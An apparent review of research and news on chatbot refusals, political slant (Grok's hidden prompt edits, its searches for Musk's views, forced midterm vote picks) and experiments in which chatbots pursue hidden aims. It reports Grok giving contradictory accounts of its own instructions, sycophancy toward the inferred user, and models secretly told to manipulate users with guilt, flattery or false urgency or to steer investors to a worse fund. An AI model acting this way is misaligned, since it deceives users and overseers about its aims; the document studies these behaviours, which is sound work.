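The experiment measured reactions to single replies, not trust. Participants were role-playing, so a refusal had no real consequences for them, and they could not ask the chatbot follow-up questions. Their reactions depended far more on whether a reply matched their expectations than on why they had asked. An unexpected refusal may therefore harm people's opinion of a chatbot more than an expected one.

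Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used partial answers less often than other kinds of refusal. Most of the reward models they tested, which score replies during training, gave partial answers low scores. The researchers see this as a gap between training and what users want. For moral advice, though, making refusals visible has some merit.

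### A question about breaking a confidence

Suppose the nurse's friend tells her that he takes sleeping tablets and is often too groggy at work to do the checks properly. He makes her promise to tell nobody. She asks a chatbot whether she should break the promise, and it could hold back in several ways:

| Kind of reply | Example | What she might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't help with that." | It was wrong even to consider telling anyone. |
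| Explained refusal | "I can't advise on this because it involves someone else's health." | Health information must stay secret whatever the risk. |
| Partial answer | Two paragraphs on why promises and patient safety both matter | There is nothing more definite to know. |

Users can mistake a refusal to answer a moral question for a moral judgment. If a nurse asks whether an act would be wrong, "I can't help with that" can easily sound like a yes, whereas a refusal to explain how to pick a lock doesn't suggest an answer to the question.

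After the explained refusal, she can ask again without mentioning the tablets, or decide that the reason is poor and take the question to the ward sister. The stated reason may not be the real one, but at least she knows that her question hasn't been answered.

Based on the experiment, she would probably be happiest with the partial answer, but that answer could also do her the most harm. Professional rules may allow or even require her to speak up when patients are in danger. If the chatbot sounded cooperative but left that out, she might not look any further.

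A better reply would state the chatbot's limits and still be useful. The chatbot could say that it won't make the decision for her, then explain when professional rules permit disclosure and ask what might happen to patients in the meantime. In August 2025 OpenAI adopted a similar policy for personal dilemmas, one that Lara and Deckers would approve of. In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI says ChatGPT shouldn't answer a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and should help the user think it through. But a user who was used to getting verdicts, and who hadn't read the announcement, would only see that ChatGPT had stopped giving them. Willison reports that the academic Casey Fiesler made a similar point. She said more caution may be wise, but people who already rely on a chatbot for advice can be hurt by suddenly losing it.

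Being open about a refusal may make people like the response less. The refusal that offered a safer topic was open about declining, and people liked it less than the partial answer. OpenAI now uses an approach it calls safe completion, which refuses the unsafe part of a request and answers the rest. The partial answer could be open or concealed, depending on whether it includes a note about what was left out.

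### Notice, choice and measured trust

If ChatGPT had labeled the nurse's second reply to show that another model answered because her message was emotional, she wouldn't have had to guess what happened. She might still have disliked the policy, but she would have known what she was objecting to. Platformer recommends that companies give users control where possible and otherwise be transparent.

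Advance notice does little for people who object to losing their choice of model. In 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users 15 days' warning and a page explaining its reasons, and the protests continued. In May 2026 it announced longer notice periods for other models, 90 days for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5. Its help page *What to expect when models change* says that transitions can feel disruptive and points users to personality settings, but it gives them no way to predict how a new model's advice will differ.

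Keeping both models available for a time also helps with that. The nurse could put her dilemma to the old and new models several times each and see whether their advice differed more than chance would explain. She would learn more from this than from any description of tone.

No published study appears to have measured the same users' trust before and after a real change of model. The closest evidence comes from *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), a study of 668,063 Reddit posts about AI chatbots that compared the mood before and after each release. Around the launch of GPT-5, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share fell by 3.5. The negative share had been rising for years, but only by about a tenth of a point a week, too slowly to account for the jump. Complaints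 eased after GPT-5.1, though Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe this as a drop in anger more than a return of enthusiasm.

Posts are a poor substitute for a trust questionnaire. Different people may have posted before and after the launch, and satisfied users had less reason to post. A user can also post furiously about OpenAI on Reddit and still follow ChatGPT's advice.

The retirement of GPT-4o gave researchers a chance to collect better evidence than Reddit posts. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept the model in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after individual subscribers lost it. Researchers could have surveyed both groups in January and March, using the same dilemmas, to see whether people still followed the advice. The groups would have differed in other ways, but each person's January answers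 would have provided a baseline.

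## Perceived political bias: Grok's instructions and user ratings of chatbots

People who suspect a company of secretly steering its chatbot can rarely check, but users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were able to do so twice in 2025. In May, a hidden instruction made Grok bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations, and in July, a new version searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. Most complaints about political bias are harder to settle because they concern a slant in ordinary answers, and there may be no instruction to find.

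### Answers about "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025 Grok began telling people on X, Musk's social network, about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) mentions a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) mentions someone who had asked about a picture of a dog. When users pointed out that the subject was irrelevant, Grok apologised and then returned to it.

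A system prompt comes before every conversation, so one added line can affect answers to any question without retraining the model. xAI said that somebody had altered Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change would have been much harder to notice if it had affected only questions about South Africa, but it also affected answers about baseball. Because Grok's replies on X are public, people could see that others were getting the same thing. Aric Toler, a reporter at The New York Times, documented the pattern that day, and two other outlets confirmed it.

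Grok's own explanations were less useful because they conflicted. It told one user that xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. In a later reply to CNBC, quoted by eWeek, it denied that it had been programmed to do so. The first answer was close to the truth, but someone who saw only one of the answers had no way to tell whether it was accurate.

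xAI restored the old prompt. Its statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), said that the change had got around the company's review process. xAI promised a stricter review and a round-the-clock monitoring team, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff responsible.

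xAI had given a similar explanation in February, after Grok stopped naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. It blamed that prompt change on an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers about the two men remained softer in April, even though xAI said the prompt was back to normal. If so, something other than the prompt was influencing them, perhaps further training. Publishing prompts would not reveal that. When someone asked xAI to disclose its other methods of control too, one of its engineers replied, "Good point."

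### Searches for Musk's opinions

In July 2025, Willison asked the new Grok 4 to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying "Israel" (Willison, 2025, *Grok*). *Grok searches for Elon Musk’s opinion before answering tough questions* reports that the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok for its opinion on the same conflict and found that 54 of its 64 citations were about Musk.

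Outsiders could discover this because Grok displays the steps it takes before answering. A model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its answer, but a list of search results records something the system did. The list shows that Grok retrieved Musk's posts but doesn't prove that they decided the answer.

Grok apparently had no instruction to do this. When Willison asked, it repeated its system prompt, which did not mention Musk and instructed it to find sources representing all sides of controversial questions. Willison guessed that Grok had combined the facts that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so searched for Musk's view when asked for its own. xAI gave a similar explanation four days later, which Willison (2025) reproduces. It said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so it could align itself with the company.

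Whether Grok searched for Musk's views depended on the wording of the question and on chance. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran several searches and produced a table of arguments for each side. For another user, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), Grok did not look up Musk's views when asked about the best kind of mango.

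xAI first added a note to the prompt saying that adopting its developers' public views was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that it was working on a fix to the model. Two days later it added a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis, whatever Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok had said.

The usual explanation for Grok's one-word verdicts, that Musk ordered the searches, is probably wrong, since nobody has found such an order. But the verdicts deserved distrust, because Musk's ownership of the company is no reason to give his opinions special weight, and a user who hadn't opened the list of steps would not have known that Grok was consulting them.

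### Instructions that moved Grok to the right

xAI gave Grok other instructions deliberately. In early July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the line about political incorrectness.

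The New York Times tested how such changes affected Grok's answers to ordinary political questions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters put 41 questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the prompts xAI had used at different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok under the May prompt declined to say without neutral statistics, but under the July prompt it named the left.

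By 11 July, the changes to Grok's instructions had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the shift. The test also shows why old prompts are worth keeping, since without them the reporters could have compared only saved answers.

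Grok seems to have changed more than other chatbots. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

### Forced votes in the 2026 midterms

The question of what shapes Grok's political answers came up again before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races. The prompt told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Each model could search the web and answered three times per race. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the counts:

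| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that picked a Democrat or a Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Share of those picking the Democrat | 97.4% | 8.3% |
| Share of those picking the Republican | 2.6% | 91.7% |
| Refusals, out of 1,437 answers | 313 | 375 |

Local circumstances made little difference to which candidates the chatbots chose. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

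Grok's choices may have come partly from its search results. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the results for 39% of its answers, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared for 23%. When the researchers turned off search and listed the candidates and their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. That test changed two things at once, so it can't show how much of Grok's lean came from searching. The researchers also noticed extra, invisible instructions in some Grok requests, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). This doesn't show that the instructions favoured Republicans, but it means a published prompt may not include everything the model receives.

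OpenAI objected that the test had used its developer interface, whereas ChatGPT refuses to tell people how to vote. Both companies' consumer apps did refuse. But Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that Parikh later used simple prompts to get recommendations from the apps, and that these recommendations largely matched the earlier ones. Parikh is more concerned about indirect questions, such as which issues matter most in an election, where the same lean could affect an answer without naming a candidate.

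Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that people asked Claude to choose how they should vote in about 0.01% of US conversations, compared with 0.51% for elections and voting in general. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures. Voters usually know little about these, so they would have more trouble recognising a slanted answer.

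### Asking users which way an answer leans

Perceived slant is the political leaning users see in an answer, as distinct from any measured error in it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured it in 2025 by collecting 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship.

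The researchers used paired comparisons, in which a person compares two models' answers to the same question. Pairs help because people use rating scales differently. One person may call an answer strongly left-wing and another mildly so, yet both may agree that it is further left than the other answer. Many such judgments across different pairs put all the models on a common scale. But comparisons alone would only rank the models, and even the one furthest to the right might lean left, so participants also judged which way the answers leaned.

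Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in those of seven. People saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

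xAI's models came second for left-leaning slant, although Musk was promoting Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI. Harrison's article appeared in May 2025, before the July prompts. A Republican who trusted Grok because of its owner would have been relying on the brand more than on the answers.

In one answer that people saw as left-leaning, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable. The answer didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime. Leaving out the other side's reasons can make an answer seem slanted even if nothing in it is false.

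When the researchers asked the models to be neutral, the answers gave arguments from both sides and used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. People saw less slant in these answers and trusted them more, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Hall later told The Washington Post that people preferred neutral answers even to those that agreed with their own party. This seems to conflict with the evidence that people trust a flattering adviser, but the difference may be that a question about the death penalty is less personal than a quarrel with a friend.

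Perceived slant is a poor measure of accuracy. Westwood and colleagues chose topics that are mostly about values, so they don't think their participants were mistaking plain facts for bias. Hall warns that this could happen on other topics, because a factually correct answer may not seem neutral. If a chatbot's answer about vaccines annoyed one party, a company that trained its models to seem less slanted would have a reason to make the answer vaguer.

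### Current models and short answers

The Washington Post repeated part of the exercise with newer models in June 2026. It used the same questions but had a reporter classify the arguments in each answer. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes the method, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the shares:

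| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya, from the right-wing network Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

The Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second point of view. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space, and OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the results. But the limit can't fully explain the one-sided answers, because 93% of Gemini's answers included both sides under the same conditions.

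In June, Grok 4.3 gave more left-leaning than right-leaning responses when the Post asked for short answers about policy. In October, Grok 4.7 overwhelmingly chose Republicans when Convovo required it to pick a candidate and allowed web searches. Because both the version and the task differed, a fair summary of Grok's political lean in one test can be a poor prediction of its lean in the other.

### Slant that matches the user

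A model's apparent politics also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models. All six leaned left on three tests, but their answers shifted considerably when the prompt identified the asker as a conservative Republican. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found the same tendency in ten models across three countries. Sometimes a politically loaded term in the question alone changed the answer.

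The effect is much smaller in real accounts. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 Americans ask ChatGPT the same election questions in the days before the midterms, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The figures are preliminary, and AI models scored the answers.

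People are probably less likely to notice this kind of slant. In the donation experiment described earlier, the more an adviser agreed with people, the less manipulative they thought it was. A Democrat and a Republican could each get an answer that leaned slightly their way, and both could think it fair. A researcher who asked users which way their answers leaned would then miss the slant, unless the researcher also showed each answer to people from the other party.

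### A warning that the chatbot favours the other party

Politicians and activists now tell people that chatbots are biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effects of such claims in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with GPT-4.1 over three rounds. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

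Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens:

- a blank waiting screen, which served as the control
- a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's views
- the same party warning, with details about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of him with a politician from the other party

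Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left and that Altman had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that ChatGPT leaned right and that Altman had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. The details about both donations were true.

Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after talking to the chatbot. Agreement fell by 1.20 points in the control group and by 0.86 points after the longer party warning, which is 28% less (95% confidence interval: 16% to 40%). The shorter party warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 23%, and the general warning made no detectable difference. In the control group, 34.4% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22.1% after the longer warning.

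The warning seems to have worked by leading people to take the chatbot seriously but argue with it more. In transcripts of the conversations, people who had read the longer version wrote more than the control group, and another AI model, which compared transcripts in pairs, judged them more argumentative. There was little sign that they had stopped paying attention or were dismissing the chatbot out of hand.

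The sycophancy warning tested by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had almost the opposite effect, lowering people's trust in a flattering chatbot but not its influence. Here, the party warning lowered general trust in chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations but reduced the chatbot's influence by more than a quarter. One likely reason is that the chatbot in the economics experiment told people they were wrong, so the warning gave them grounds to keep disagreeing, whereas the flattering chatbot agreed with people. The party warning was also more specific, since it stated the direction of the bias and, in the longer version, a motive.

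The experiment used one model, one short conversation per person and questions about economics. Moral views may be harder to change even without a warning, which would leave less persuasion for a warning to reduce. The chatbot also had secret instructions to persuade, so some wariness was reasonable even though its arguments were meant to be truthful.

### What a warning can and can't tell people

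DiGiuseppe and Robison gave opposite warnings about the same model, and the warnings did not have clearly different effects on Democrats and Republicans. People couldn't check how politically slanted the training data was, and couldn't have found out from three rounds about rent control. Such a warning can therefore discredit a sound adviser as easily as a slanted one.

Suppose a warning makes people 28% less likely to accept whatever a chatbot argues, true or false. If 90 of every 100 claims they would otherwise have accepted are true, the warning stops them from accepting about 3 false claims and 25 true ones. If only 10 were true, the numbers would be reversed. In the experiment, the chatbot defended the consensus among economists, so if the economists are right, the warning left people worse informed. The study did not test the warning on a chatbot arguing for something false, where the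 same scepticism could have protected people.

A warning can also mislead when every statement in it is true. Altman's donations to both sides are public, but each participant learned only about his donations to one side. A chief executive's donation is also weak evidence of how a model answers questions about trade deficits. The discovery that Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions was much stronger evidence, because it concerned how the model reached particular answers and anyone with an account could try to reproduce it.

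A warning about bias is more useful if it shows people where to look. If the nurse hears that a chatbot tends to leave out the employer's arguments on questions about trade unions, she can test that claim by asking for those arguments. If they turn out to be good, she has learned something about her question as well as about the chatbot. Hearing that the chatbot "is left-wing" only gives her a reason to argue with its later answers.

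### What developers measure as even-handedness

Developers mostly test whether a model treats opposing political sides alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with the prompts in each pair requesting the same kind of help from opposite political positions. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then to argue that the law weakens healthcare.

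Another model grades the replies on three measures. The first, even-handedness, is whether both replies are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The other two measures are how often replies acknowledge opposing views and how often the tested model refuses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, which is a conflict of interest, but GPT-5's judgments of even-handedness matched Sonnet's 92% of the time.

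Scores for newer Claude models are at least as high. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) says that Anthropic reported 99% for three newer models that October. The site ran its own 36 prompt pairs on two of the three and found them even-handed on at least 34, but the test is too small to confirm the 99% figure. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI, using its own measure, found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models.

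A high score on Anthropic's test doesn't guarantee neutral answers to direct questions. A model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still oppose it when asked whether to abolish it. Grok 4 scored 96% a few months after the Times found that xAI's prompts had moved its answers to the right. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in response to 43% of the Post's questions, although Claude models released before and after it scored 95% or more. Most users ask only once, from one side, and even Opus 4.1, the best model on Anthropic's measure of opposing views, acknowledged them in only 46% of its replies.

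Developers could also raise such scores by making models vague. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tries to prevent this by giving each answer two scores. One places the answer on a five-point scale, using a left-wing and a right-wing answer as reference points. The other rewards answers that are substantive and reach a real conclusion. Anthropic instead wants Claude to avoid unsolicited opinions on contested questions and help users reach their own view. So people working on the problem disagree about whether a neutral answer should have a conclusion.

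Measured bias also depends on the grader. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) had eight models act out political dilemmas and used three AI judges to score them from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39, but the judges gave 15.5 to a reply written to be balanced. Relative to that reply, the Claude model's 25 is a left lean of about 9 points. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that it might have no overall lean.

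### Neutrality on moral questions

A chatbot can answer a factual question fairly by following the evidence, even if the answer pleases one party. Suppose the nurse asks how many patients are harmed by skipped medication checks. If the best studies agree, giving equal space to someone who denies the problem would make the answer worse. A user who thought the correct figure was biased would be mistaken, and the chatbot could show why.

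Suppose she asks instead whether she may refuse to assist at an abortion. The chatbot can report the law and her employer's rules accurately, but these don't settle what she ought to do. She has to weigh her conscience against the patient's needs and the burden on colleagues who would take her place. People who agree on every fact still weigh these considerations differently, so there is no agreed correct answer to use in checking a reply for bias.

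Giving each side equal space still requires someone to decide which sides to include. In the Post's test, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for its resources. Some readers would call that balanced, and others would say that it made conquest look respectable. A developer could include only positions that many people hold, but then the range would depend on the country and the decade. Anthropic wants Claude to prefer neutral terms, but whether the nurse reads "fetus" or "unborn child", one side or the other will think the wording favors their opponents.

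Declining to take a position isn't neutral in its effects either, since, as Hall points out, a cautious answer may favour the status quo. A balanced list of considerations leaves the nurse having to justify refusing if the hospital expects nurses to assist, but free to refuse if it lets them opt out. She may also have wanted help reaching a decision, which a list only partly provides.

Moral advice can carry a political lean even when the question doesn't seem political. In Khetan and Khetan's scenarios, the models scored on average about 17 out of 20 for egalitarianism, but about 6 for deference to authority and 7 for attachment to tradition. If a chatbot weighs values this way when the nurse asks about her colleague, it might give less weight to the ward's chain of command than she would. Paired prompts about healthcare law would not detect this, and she would see no party label to make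 her suspicious.

Ceren Budak, who studies technology and political polarisation at the University of Michigan, told the Post that companies should make their models' values clear so that people know what they are using. A chatbot could do some of this in its answers. It could tell the nurse that its advice puts patient safety above loyalty, and how the advice would change if she put loyalty first. She could then disagree with the ranking without having to decide whether the chatbot is biased.

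## Advisers with hidden aims

Users noticed Grok's hidden instruction about South Africa because it affected answers about baseball. A hidden aim that fits the conversation is harder to spot. Several experiments in 2026 tested how much a chatbot with such an aim can change people's minds, and what might protect them.

### Everyday advice from a chatbot with an agenda

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice about money, work, health, privacy or relationships. For two-thirds of them, the researchers gave the model a hidden aim. The harmful aims were to make people depend on the model, put productivity ahead of their wellbeing, extract personal data, get them to spend money, or push a particular worldview. Each aim also had a prosocial version. For example, the harmful commercial assistant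 steered people towards sponsored options, while the prosocial one steered them towards cheaper options.

The researchers also listed 17 tactics that a manipulative chatbot might use. Some play on the user's emotions through guilt, fear or flattery. Some apply social pressure, such as claiming that everyone in the user's field is doing something. Others exploit how people process information, for example by presenting one option as the default or saying that time is running out.

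The classification separates whether something is manipulation from whether it is wrong. Whether it is wrong depends on who benefits, how vulnerable the user is, and how easily the user could undo the result. A chatbot that secretly used guilt to make people rest more would be manipulating them, though perhaps not wrongly.

Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Assistants with harmful aims shifted ratings by about 10 points in the intended direction. Giving the model a profile of the participant's personality and values made no clear difference (10.4 points with the profile, 9.7 without). Prosocial aims had no detectable effect. The average shift was 5.8 points across all the hidden aims, compared with 1.4 for assistants without one.

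Shen and colleagues suggest that people already agreed with many of the prosocial positions and had little room to move further toward them, so the result doesn't mean that bad aims are inherently more persuasive. Results also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. A smaller study with Gemini 2.5 Flash found belief changes of a similar size, but the comparison didn't account for their direction, so it is weak evidence that Gemini steered people equally well.

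### Labels that expose the tactics

A follow-up study, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people could resist such an adviser if they could see what it was doing. The 488 American participants asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for advice, and in every case it had a harmful hidden aim. About half used an ordinary chat window, and the rest used DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative replies.

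After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM users saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users who clicked on the reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might be affecting them, and its possible aim. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

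Suppose the hospital's chatbot wrote to the nurse, "Someone as thoughtful as you will see that going to the regulator would hurt the whole ward." DISARM might highlight "someone as thoughtful as you", label it as flattery, and add that the chatbot may be trying to keep complaints inside the hospital.

Without labels, people moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim. With labels they moved 3.3 points, which is 78% less. They also thought much less of the adviser. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations (Cohen's d):

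| Rating, out of 7 | Without labels | With labels | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| Had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| Reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −0.78 |
| Capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
| Plan to follow at least some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |

The smaller drop for "capable" makes sense, since an adviser can be skilled and still work against the user. But ratings of "reliable", which counts towards capacity trust in the Multidimensional Measure of Trust, fell almost as far as those of "ethical". People may have taken "reliable" to mean that they could depend on the adviser, which involves its motives as well as its skill.

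In the labelled conversations, only 4.6% of users' messages challenged the chatbot's intentions, for example by asking whether it was trying to manipulate them. More messages disputed the content of its advice (28.4%) or showed no resistance (40.5%). People who resisted less moved further towards the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28), although they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

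Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs. People without labels gained this confidence while the chatbot was steering them, so it was no sign that they had reasoned well.

The experiment can't show which part of DISARM produced the effect, because everyone in the labelled group got the notice, the tags, the explanations and the summary. Some people may have changed their answers less because the notice made it obvious what the researchers were studying. Participants also had to send at least seven messages, whereas a real user who saw such a notice might leave.

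### Distrust that spreads to other assistants

At the end, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim. Participants had rated AI assistants in general before the study, and they now did so again:

| Statement about AI assistants in general | No labels, before and after | Labels, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26, 5.04 | 5.22, 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60, 4.54 | 4.61, 4.18 |
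| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03, 4.52 | 4.83, 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without checking | 3.29, 2.99 | 3.47, 3.07 |

General trust fell in both groups, although the small drop in the first group's belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind could be due to chance. The largest drops were in the belief that assistants are honest about their aims. Smith and colleagues attribute the decline to meeting a manipulative chatbot. But nobody in the study talked to an honest one, and participants gave their second rating after learning of the chatbot's hidden aim, so learning of it may have lowered trust more than the conversation did. The study also didn't test whether the distrust lasted.

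Some of this wider distrust was reasonable, because participants had learned that an ordinary commercial model will pursue a hidden aim when instructed to, and that they might not notice. They could infer little about how often other chatbots mislead people from one that researchers had set up to do so. Still, a drop of about half a point in the belief that assistants are open about their aims seems a fair response to what they had learned. Concluding that all assistants give useless advice would be less fair, and participants' opinion of assistants' competence did fall less.

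### Why the labels would be hard to produce in practice

The researchers had the chatbot choose a tactic and an aim before it wrote each reply. DISARM displayed that plan but didn't detect any manipulation itself. A hospital that wanted to steer its nurses would be unlikely to show them the plan.

Smith and colleagues had first tried to work from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies independently, and a language model labelled the same replies. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the two people ranged from 0.352 to 0.486, which is moderate at best. Between the model and the people it ranged from 0.010 to 0.106, barely above chance, so the model's labels were of little use.

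The 78% reduction therefore shows what labels might achieve, but nobody can produce those labels yet. A better classifier may not fully solve the problem, because people disagree about the right answers. Shen and colleagues had a similar difficulty, as two trained annotators chose the same tactic for only 55% of replies. Those annotators agreed much more about how strongly an assistant was pursuing its hidden aim, but they rated only 17 conversations for this.

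Shen and colleagues also had language models predict how much a conversation would change someone's belief. The predictions correlated moderately with the real changes (about 0.4). Such predictions could help find influential conversations, but they can't identify manipulative ones, since a good argument changes beliefs too.

### A bank's interest in the choice of fund

Disclosing who profits from the advice is much easier than labelling tactics. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested such a disclosure with 3,700 people. Of these, 2,300 acted as investors, and the rest played advisers or stood in for a bank. Each investor decided how much to pay into a savings plan and then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Their earnings depended on the result.

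The first fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. The second took 6 units and 3%. For someone paying in 100 units at a time, the share that earns the index's return and reaches the investor is:

first fund: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2

second fund: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2

The second fund is better here no matter how the market moves, because both figures are multiplied by the same return. The first is better for payments below about 67 units. So, unlike moral advice, the experiment had a correct answer that didn't depend on anyone's values or appetite for risk.

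Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose correctly. The others consulted GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one of the two funds, or a human adviser who earned a commission for promoting one. These are the shares who chose the better fund:

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
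| Human without special expertise | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Human working as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, representing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on the investors' choice. Knowing this made no clear difference. The study could have missed a benefit of around eight percentage points, but even with that benefit, most of the misled investors would have ended up with the worse fund.

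Knowing more about investing didn't protect people much, either. Those who made larger payments tended to be more financially literate, and 87.7% of them chose correctly without advice. When the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, only 47.9% did. Misled investors were also fairly satisfied with the advice, rating the neutral chatbot 3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.08 from investors it had steered to the better fund.

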